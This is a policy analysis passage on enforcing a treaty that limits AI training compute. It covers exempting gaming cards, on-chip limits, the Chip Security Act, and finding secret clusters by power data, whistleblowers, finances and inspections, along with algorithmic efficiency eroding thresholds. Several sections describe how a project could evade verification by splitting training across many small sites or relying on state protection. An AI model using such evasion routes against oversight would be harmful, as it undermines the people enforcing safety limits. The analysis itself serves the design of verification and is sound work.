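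### What Nvidia has already tried

At the end of 2017, Nvidia added a ban on data centre use to the licence for its GeForce drivers, the software that operates its gaming cards. It made an exception for blockchain processing and told reporters that it didn't mean to stop smaller-scale, non-commercial research. The ban is a contract term, not a technical limit, so it deters companies that worry about lawsuits or need Nvidia's support. It would not deter a government project, and Chinese companies installed gaming cards in large numbers despite it. Still, if reputable cloud companies avoid gaming cards, a data centre full of them looks more suspicious.

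The closest precedent for a card that runs at full speed for one use and slowly for another is Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter. In early 2021, miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could hardly find any. So in February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, and later added similar limiters to new versions of several other cards. The driver detected mining and slowed it, while games ran at full speed. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware also checked one another to keep users from removing the limit. The limiter began to fail on some cards within weeks, and by May 2022 miners could mine at nearly full speed on most of the limited cards.

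Nvidia wanted to get more cards to gamers during a shortage, so even a year of partial protection may have been worthwhile. A treaty would need a limit that lasts as long as the card. The technical problem would also be harder, because Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation, whereas AI training takes many forms and uses much of the same arithmetic as features in modern games. The people who wanted to defeat the limiter were mostly hobbyists and small businesses, and a state would have far more engineers. The limiter's failure is only weak evidence against a fixed set, though, because the limiter relied heavily on a driver that recognised one kind of work, and a fixed set would not have to recognise anything.

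### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

In late 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some of these functions in exported chips. The most detailed recent version of the Chip Security Act is Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June as an addition to a larger bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a location check through a trusted server, but it could also be a periodic audit or a statement from an American company that all its chips are accounted for.

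The June text excludes chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, so it does not cover gaming cards. It also excludes all chips inside the United States. It would not direct the department to require kill switches, location-based shutdowns or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. Fixed sets and expiring licences therefore go well beyond what the Act would require. Earlier wording, shown in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have had officials study ways to verify what chips were computing and to alter illegally acquired chips, neither of which the June text mentions.

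A July news report published by the Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), predicted that the Act would join the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, the Act was not yet law, and both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

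Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version of the Act for making inspections optional and only "periodic", since audits work best at random times or at short notice. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the June text has the same gap. The Commerce Department could close it by choosing location checks or requiring unannounced audits.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The announcement doesn't extend the software to gaming cards.

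### Privacy at home and makers' objections

None of these laws or tools affects a home computer, but a treaty requiring limits built into gaming cards would. Some mechanisms would be much more intrusive than others.

| Mechanism | Benefit against aggregation of gaming cards | Cost to an ordinary owner |
|---|---|---|
| Slower outgoing links | makes large groups less efficient | no data collected; some professional work runs more slowly |
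| Fixed set | also limits the model one group can hold | no data on use; adding or replacing a card in a set needs approval |
| Expiring licence | restricts how much each card can compute | issuer knows which cards are active and can disable them |
| Location check | shows the region but not the building | server knows roughly where the owner lives and when the card is online |
| Monitored host | could reveal a forbidden training run | a record of activity on a private computer |

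Location checks seem to offer the worst tradeoff for gaming cards, since they collect data about every owner and do little to help find a cluster. A monitored host could help much more, but it comes close to the policing of personal computers that Shavit calls unacceptable. Slower links and fixed sets protect privacy best because they work without reporting anything.

Chipmakers' objections have mostly been about security and feasibility. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches into chips would help hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a similar concern about the Act. This is a serious objection to licences, because anyone who stole the issuer's signing key or attacked its servers might be able to shut down millions of computers. It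 is a weak objection to a fixed outgoing limit, because nobody controls that limit remotely. Huizenga's text partly addresses the concern by not directing officials to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, but Nvidia put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the decision was part of a shift away from the company's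 past opposition to tighter controls. But the decision shows only that location software is feasible in data centres, and a fixed set for gaming cards would need new engineering.

Chipmakers might cooperate more readily if they gained something. CNAS proposed in December 2024 that the government fund research on these mechanisms and promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips that have them. The promise would be worth little for most gaming cards, which already need no export licence, but it might work for the fastest ones. Nvidia might have preferred to sell China a full-speed card with slower outgoing links instead of the weakened RTX 5090D.

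### Years of development and 170 million old cards

Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimated that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the full functions, and another four years to get them into enough chips. In April 2026, more than two years after that estimate, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as requiring research and development, meaning it was technically plausible but had no working prototype. If firms began serious work in 2027, the functions would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035 by that estimate. An outgoing limit would probably take less time, since makers already control the speed of a card's links.

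Limits in consumer chips would also be hard to secure. Ansari argues that a treaty needs chips that show signs of tampering, but that they don't have to be tamper-proof, and notes that the IAEA works on the same principle. That standard is realistic for data centres, where inspectors can examine the chips, but not for gaming cards at home, where no inspector would see the damage. A limit in a gaming card would have to withstand tampering by its owner for years without inspection, which is a much higher standard.

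Even a perfect limit would apply only to new cards. The roughly 170 million already in use would keep working without it, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 0.02% of them, or 39,000. Built-in limits could therefore do little to enforce a ban at that level until most of today's cards had broken or been scrapped. They would help sooner with a ban at 10^27 FLOP, because a project would have to collect about 3.9 million old cards, or more than 2% of those in use.

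## How could an unregistered cluster be found without searching homes?

Sales records and built-in limits would miss most of the 170 million gaming cards already in use, so a verifier also needs ways to find undeclared clusters. A very large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat. To find a small one, the verifier mostly needs payment records or someone who knows about the cluster and is willing to talk.

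### What satellites and power data can find

An appendix to MIRI's draft treaty rates eleven methods of finding AI chips. The table shows how Scher and colleagues rate eight of them for a government searching its own territory. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, and a dash means they don't expect the method to help.

| Method | 10,000 or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | somewhat useful | – | – |
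| Monitoring power use | somewhat useful | – | – | – |
| Tracking sales | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |
| Interviews and informants | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
| Sting operations | – | – | very useful | very useful |
| Watching the black market | – | somewhat useful | very useful | very useful |
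| Whistleblower programmes | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |

Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts, not counting the servers and cooling around them. A site of that size typically has its own substation and gives off enough heat to show up in thermal images. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre, because smelters are among the few other buildings that need so much electricity.

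Koopmanschap and Barten also put the limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Neither work gives measured detection rates, so their agreement shows only that informed people have similar expectations and doesn't establish that the method works. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and treat satellite images only as a supplement to other evidence, because a deliberately hidden data centre or training spread over many small sites would be hard to spot in them.

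The draft's timetable also puts large sites first. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest. A cluster just above the limit of 16 would take about two years to reach the ban threshold, but one with 100 H100s would need only 117 days, so it could finish a forbidden run well before the authorities were due to find it. The appendix lists no methods for a lone H100 and gives its registration deadline as "Never".

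### A cluster beside a household

Seventeen H100s, the smallest number above the draft's speed limit, draw 11.9 kilowatts at 700 watts each. That is about as much as ten average American homes, which each use about 1.2 kilowatts averaged over a year, so Scher and colleagues overstate the chips' power use when they compare one H100 to one home. With servers and cooling, the total is closer to 20 kilowatts. An electric car can draw half that while it charges, but only for a few hours. Using 20 kilowatts day and night would stand out in a utility's records for a house, but not for a restaurant or workshop.

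Gaming cards are easier to notice because they use about four times as much power for the same speed. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, so the 76 needed to exceed the speed limit would draw 44 kilowatts, as much as 36 average homes. A typical modern American house has a 200-amp connection, which can supply at most 48 kilowatts, and less than that continuously, so running all 76 cards there at full power would be close to impossible. If the draft's memory limit applies to gaming cards, 41 would be enough to exceed it, drawing 24 kilowatts. A house could supply that much, but the utility would almost certainly notice.

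Few homes could power a large cluster of gaming cards, so a verifier looking for undeclared clusters can concentrate on commercial buildings. This makes the search less intrusive than it first appears.

The appendix sorts clusters by speed, which understates how visible gaming cards are, because they draw more power than H100s for the same speed. The 39,000 cards that could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days are as fast as about 5,900 H100s. At around 500 watts each, they would draw nearly 20 megawatts, as much as 28,000 H100s. If they were all in one building, they would be well within the range where satellites and power data are useful. The 3,900 cards needed for 10^24 FLOP in the same time would draw about 2 megawatts, and it is doubtful whether these methods would find them.

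A project spread over many small sites is much harder to detect from its electricity use, because each site uses no more than an ordinary business. Finding such a project therefore depends on information from people.

### Why people matter more at small sites

Baker and colleagues set small-scale computing aside because checking it could mean intruding on consumer hardware and would require more precise measurements. They admit, though, that running an advanced model might be dangerous even on a small scale.

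Their definition of a large cluster includes chips in many places if one organisation controls them, so it would cover a secret project with thousands of chips split into groups too small to count on their own. They expect whistleblower programmes to work in such a case, because splitting up the chips doesn't reduce the number of people who have to keep the secret and may well increase it. MIRI estimates that a violator who trained across small sites would need tens of thousands of them, with technicians visiting each one to set up and maintain the equipment.

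Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower programme in which employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared to the verifier, so that they could recognise a false statement. Employees would also regularly meet the verifier's staff in person, which would make it harder for an employer or a government to silence them. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards, and it would limit what employees may disclose to protect trade secrets.

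Much of this assumes a known employer that has made a declaration. Nobody has declared a hidden cluster, and the person who notices it may be an electrician or a landlord who knows nothing about AI. A limit on hardware helps because an electrician can't tell whether a computer has passed 10^24 FLOP, but can see that a storeroom holds two hundred graphics cards.

Whistleblowers need legal protection too. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and others were not illegal. A treaty would partly solve this problem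 by making training above the threshold an offence. It would still have to override confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting such training.

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on another country, at every cluster size, but only somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory. They expect some people inside a secret project to share the fear of superintelligence that led to the treaty. They are less sure about paying whistleblowers, since governments might see this as paying their citizens to betray their country.

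### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The United States has come close to creating a reward programme for reports about chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal chip exports to BIS. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) sets out the main terms. Someone whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation into any credible report within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill also provides for confidentiality and protection from retaliation.

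The rewards for reporting violations could be large. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and the programme would cover penalties above $1 million. IAPS gives the example of TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million AI chip dies that reached the Chinese company Huawei through front companies. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, and a person who reported the violation could have received $300 million. The violation became known only when an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart.

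The bill is modelled on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. IAPS says the programme has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in the past decade and has received reports from more than 130 countries. IAPS calls the programme's effect on the number of violations "understudied", though existing research suggests it has reduced accounting fraud and insider trading. Some evidence also suggests that people will report chip smuggling without a reward. In March 2025, police in Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip.

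The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The Senate took up an amended text on 20 May (Congressional Record, 2026) and passed the bill unanimously that week, and it then went to the House. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe three chip measures in the annual defence bill, but the whistleblower programme is not among them, so it probably still needs its own House vote.

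Even if the Act becomes law, it won't help find an American warehouse full of gaming cards, because filling one breaks no export rule. A verification agreement would need a similar programme for its own offences, but paying rewards out of fines, as the Act does, would not work as well. IAPS already warns that BIS may be unable to make small foreign resellers pay, which leaves a potential whistleblower with little reason to come forward. A government that runs a secret cluster will not pay a fine either. The verifier would need a separate fund for rewards, and would probably have to offer informants and their families somewhere safe to live.

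Paying rewards only from fines helps protect ordinary owners, because a false report earns nothing. The SEC also requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is true, and it bans people who file frivolous reports. A programme that invited reports about computers in private homes would need these safeguards even more, since neighbours and former partners might use it to settle quarrels.

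### Following money and parts

Financial investigators can look for spending that makes no sense for the business. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up and whether its stated activities fit its aims. Their example is an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. A company can forge its accounts, but doing so involves more people, any of whom might report it.

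At the RTX 5090's launch price, the 39,000 cards in the earlier example would cost $78 million. Running them for 100 days at 500 watts each would use 47 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing several million dollars. An animation studio with a long list of films could explain such purchases more easily than a new company with no customers. Investigators can ask buyers to explain them without entering a building or collecting data on people who own one or two cards.

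Servers, network switches and cooling equipment also leave records. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing equipment sellers, ventilation engineers and data-centre staff, among others. Baker and colleagues add that staff hiding a violation may contradict one another in interviews. They would limit questions to an agreed list to protect trade secrets, and they advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

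For small clusters, Scher and colleagues emphasize police work more. Officers could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, and they could watch repair shops and smuggling networks. Stings work only domestically, since one country can't easily run them in another. Governments could also buy chips from owners who would rather sell than register, including broken chips that somebody might otherwise repair. For gaming cards, offering to buy large second-hand lots would be more practical than offering to buy from every gamer.

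### How many sites can stay secret?

Suppose a secret project has n sites, and each has the same chance q of exposure while the project lasts. If the sites are independent, they all stay secret with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one comes to light is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each of 100 sites independently has a 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 87%. The number of sites depends on the cluster limit and the size of the run. If each site stays within the speed of 16 H100s and matches the efficiency of the Pluralis run, completing a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 37 sites, and completing one of 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes about 370.

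| Chance of exposure at each site | 37 sites | 100 sites | 370 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 10% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 39% | 84% |
| 2% | 53% | 87% | 99.9% |

A low cluster limit helps enforce a high training threshold even if inspectors can almost never find an individual site. It helps much less with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because a project then needs too few sites for the small chances of finding each one to add up. Applying the memory limit to gaming cards would raise the number of sites needed and improve the odds of detection.

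The same formula applies to people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft, whose data centres OpenAI used. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94% for a team of 287 and 26% for a team of 30. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of this work, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation, though construction and maintenance would still need workers.

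Nobody knows the value of q for either sites or people, and the assumption of independence is probably wrong. Sites that belong to one project share the same security rules, suppliers and leaders, so their risks of exposure rise and fall together. If there is an even chance that security is excellent at all 100 sites (q = 0.1%) or poor at all of them (q = 3.9%), the average q is still 2%, but the chance of at least one exposure is 54%, compared with 87% if the sites were independent.

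State protection is the most important shared cause. Baker and colleagues warn that a government can staff every site with a small, vetted group that it keeps under surveillance. It can also tell the police to ignore a landlord's report. Adding sites then adds little risk of discovery, because the same government suppresses the evidence at all of them. The formula is most believable for a company or criminal group hiding from its own government, and least believable for a rival state, which a treaty's members would worry about most. To detect a rival state's cluster, the verifier needs sources that state does not control, mainly foreign intelligence and whistleblowers who can leave the country.

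MIRI points out that inspecting one site may also produce evidence that links it to the others and reveals the whole operation. The formula still gives the chance of the first exposure, and that exposure may be enough to end the project.

However, a site counts as exposed only if somebody recognises it as part of a forbidden run. Each site in this example is small enough to be legal on its own, so a visitor might see a room of graphics cards, believe the owner's story about rendering films, and leave. This makes q lower than the chance that an outsider sees the equipment.

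### Challenge inspections

When evidence points to a particular place, a treaty member could ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. Under MIRI's draft, the accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining country can ask the Executive Council for help, including an inspection. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer, and think that even five may be too long.

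Five days is short enough for a large data centre, since nobody can empty one unnoticed in that time. But a small cluster is easy to move, so an inspection that follows a week of correspondence may find an empty room. The verifier would therefore need to be able to request the visit and the explanation at the same time. It could also request records that are harder to remove, such as electricity bills and delivery notes.

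Inspectors at a suspected small site would first count the cards and calculate whether their combined speed or memory exceeds the limit, which would be a violation in itself. Otherwise, the inspectors would have to show that the site was working with other sites, which is much harder.

MIRI also suggests that the United States and China could inspect sites at random. This is reasonable for registered chips, which a verifier would sample anyway. But random visits to places that hold only exempt hardware would remove most of the exemption and rarely find anything.

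### Recognising training from a chip's behaviour

In principle, a verifier could skip these investigations and look for chips that show signs of training a model. Training a model and using it day to day produce different patterns of chip activity, and a simple reading such as power draw may be enough to tell them apart. Baker and colleagues call this workload classification. They consider it useful in data centres but too coarse to complete any of the main verification tasks, because it can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

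With gaming cards, the bigger problem is their number. Suppose a classifier checked each of 170 million cards once and was right 99% of the time, both for cards in a forbidden run and for all others. It would correctly flag about 38,600 of the 39,000 cards in a secret run of 10^25 FLOP. It would also flag 1.7 million other cards, so only about one alarm in 45 would be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%. Many of the false alarms would come from hobbyists and students who really were training models, but small and legal ones.

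Getting these readings would also require every private computer to continuously report its graphics card's activity to a server that the verifier trusts. That would defeat the purpose of exempting owners from registration and inspection, because their cards would be monitored more closely than many registered chips, which an inspector may see once in several years.

Electricity meters could measure power use without any software on the computer, but they would be less precise and would reveal when people sleep, cook and go on holiday. Classifying workloads makes more sense after other evidence has led investigators to a site, when it could help show what a particular group of cards had been doing.

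### When could inspectors enter a home?

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected a man of growing marijuana under strong lamps. They pointed a thermal camera at his house from the street and found that part of it was unusually warm. They used that image, his electricity bills and tips from informants to get a search warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that using the camera was itself a search and that the agents had needed a warrant for it. A verifier that scanned American homes for the heat of graphics cards would face the same objection.

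Detailed power readings have some legal protection too. In 2018, a federal appeals court considered smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. It held that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable one, because the city was running an electricity supply and not looking for crimes. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the police had easy access to the readings. Using the readings to look for secret clusters would come close to that situation.

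An older decision, *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), is more favourable to inspectors. The Supreme Court required a warrant for safety inspections of homes but allowed judges to grant one for a whole area, without suspicion of any particular house. This gives a government only a weak argument for random checks of graphics cards, because the court relied partly on the fact that housing inspections do not aim to discover crimes, as a search for forbidden training would.

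The Chemical Weapons Convention also leaves room for these protections. It requires a country to give challenge inspectors as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on searches and property. If an owner in the United States refuses entry for a challenge inspection, American law requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence at that particular place.

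Probable cause would be a sensible minimum for searching private homes under an AI treaty. An independent judge should have to find it likely that the address holds undeclared hardware above the limit, or chips used in a forbidden joint run. The evidence should include something specific to computing, such as a delivery of dozens of graphics cards or a witness who has seen them. A high electricity bill alone should not be enough, because a kiln, a heated pool or a cryptocurrency miner could explain it. An unchecked anonymous tip should not be enough either. The warrant should let inspectors count the cards and examine how they were used, but not read the household's other files.

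This standard would protect people only where judges are independent of the investigators. In China, the police can approve their own search warrants. The treaty could require the verifier to put its evidence in writing before any home inspection and let officials from other member countries review it afterwards. This would at least make it harder to use the treaty as a pretext for searching a dissident's flat.

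Home searches should be rare. One home can't power a large cluster, so a project that relied on homes would need hundreds or thousands of them, and someone to recruit the owners, pay them and distribute the work. Investigators would usually learn more by tracing the organiser through bank records and the servers that coordinate the run than by searching any one participant's home.

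## Will the exemption stay safe as training needs less compute?

The estimates of what exempt cards could train all assume that a given model needs a fixed amount of compute. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the same cluster can produce a better model every year. An exemption that is safe when a treaty begins could therefore become dangerous even if nobody buys more chips.

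### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the fall in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), measured progress against AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Language models have improved faster, at roughly two to six times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

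Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year. Most tests of AI models become too easy within a year or two, so no single test can compare models over a long period. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability C grows with the logarithm of training compute F:

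C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which share a training method. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and capability stays the same, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of

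e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only three families of four models each. Llama 2 alone would give a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was a factor of 9.

Under the assumptions of MIRI's draft treaty, the largest exempt cluster, 16 H100s, would take two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long the same cluster would take in later years to train a model as capable as the best one that can be trained with 10^24 FLOP today.

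| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 81 days | 27 days |
| 6 | 4 months | 20 days | 3 days |
| 9 | 81 days | 9 days | 1 day |

The draft sets its limits by counting training operations, so it would eventually stop covering equally capable models as training needs less compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 1.7 × 10^23 after one year, which the draft would monitor but not ban. After three years it would take less than 5 × 10^21, and nobody would have to report it.

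A small cluster might not get the full benefit of better algorithms. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and help much only in large ones. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this. The owner of a secret cluster would also have to know the new methods, many of which companies keep to themselves.

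But progress may be speeding up. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, forecasts based on past rates will be too low.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders had generally assumed they took more. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and calls it bad news for most agreements that rely on compute verification.

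Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied more cautiously that the strongest models, such as Claude Fable, may have used more compute, since the statement covers only "most" models. Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks the consequences for verification depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which Anthropic's statement doesn't establish.

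A run of 10^26 FLOP is still far beyond a small exempt cluster. Sixteen H100s would need 200 years for it, and finishing in 100 days would take about 390,000 gaming cards at the efficiency of the Pluralis run. But if the compute needed falls sixfold each year, training an equally capable model in two years' time would take about 11,000 cards, which a medium-sized company could afford. The statement matters mainly because it lowers the estimate of how much compute frontier models need now. Anyone who assumed 10^27 FLOP has over a year less safety margin than they thought.

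### Following the frontier or stopping a capability

A compute threshold can be used to monitor the most advanced developers or to prevent anyone from gaining a particular dangerous capability. Only the second purpose requires repeatedly lowering the threshold, as training needs less compute, towards the amount that home computers can provide.

Suppose a rule covers only the largest training runs because it is meant to give society early notice of new abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in those runs has grown about fivefold a year. If each operation also becomes six times as productive each year, the largest runs advance as though their compute had grown about thirtyfold. An exempt cluster of constant size gets only the sixfold gain, so it falls further behind every year and the exemption stays safe.

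A rule like this can still miss its target if its threshold is a fixed number of FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which place duties on developers of frontier models, both use 10^26 FLOP. It also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). The change would bring more of the leading companies' models under the rules without affecting gamers.

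A treaty meant to prevent a capability from existing faces a harder problem. Its compute threshold has to fall as fast as the compute needed for that capability, and nobody knows how low that will go. MIRI's draft is such a treaty, because it would stop the frontier from moving while better algorithms brought small clusters closer to it. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute needed fell sixfold in a year, a model of that quality would then fall below the ban's threshold.

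Regulators could measure models' capabilities directly instead of counting the operations used to train them. Kaplan proposes using test scores alongside other indicators to pace development. This suits companies that admit inspectors, but verifiers can't test a model they haven't found, so they would still need a limit on hardware for secret projects.

### Models that already exist

Hardware exemptions have never prevented people from copying, adapting or running a published model. Such open-weight models are now close to the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have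 reached those scores sooner with models they had not released.

The largest open-weight models don't fit in a gaming card's memory, but that is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090*, Axel Labs (2026), which is developing software for private AI computers, demonstrated a 748-billion-parameter model on one 24 GB gaming card, with most of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory. The model wrote 79 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read. This was the company's own demonstration with a single user, and the machine had a server processor and used 468 GiB of system memory, which hardly any home computer has. But a small business could buy such a machine, and it would be well within MIRI's limits on chip speed and accelerator memory.

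Smaller models can run on ordinary consumer hardware. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports that a $4,000 desktop computer ran Qwen3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, at about 20 tokens a second. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 27 GB, so it would also fit on an RTX 5090.

People can already use exempt hardware to do any harm these models make possible, so a training limit can only prevent capabilities that these models lack.

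Adapting a published model could produce some of those capabilities. In figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. The gains apparently came from reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI had far more compute than any owner of exempt chips. Still, gains this large are a good reason for MIRI's separate limit on further training of existing models.

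### Lowering the line

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier has to monitor more and more compute as efficiency improves, or else monitor a great deal from the start. If the largest exempt cluster must always need two years to match what 10^24 FLOP can do today, MIRI's cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to 2.7 after one year and 0.44 after two, at the sixfold rate. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of the speed of an H100, so a single card would exceed the limit after about two and a half years, or after four years at a threefold rate.

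Smaller reductions in the limit would help only briefly. Halving it to eight H100s, as Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer, would offset less than five months of progress if the compute needed for training falls sixfold each year. Lowering the limit is a reasonable way to correct a threshold that turns out to be too high, but continually lowering it would eventually require people to register ordinary gaming computers, which the exemption exists to avoid.

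### Restricting research or publishing it

A treaty could try to stop people from finding better algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. The ban would presumably cover research on training large models with gaming cards over home internet connections.

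Plan A, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would delay superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this openness as radical. Roughly, anyone could see whatever a researcher at an AI company can see, including training code, and run the same experiments. Governments would then discuss any work that worried them and might agree to ban it.

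Publication helps governments notice a dangerous method, but it also gives that method to every secret project. According to backslashN, Plan A treats this as acceptable because the verifier would be watching every cluster large enough to use the published methods. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, more unwatched clusters are large enough to use those methods. Another forum user infers that the pause couldn't last as long as Plan A aims for. That seems right, although a plan that expects to reach superintelligence in 2040 needs its hardware limits to hold for less time than one that might last many decades.

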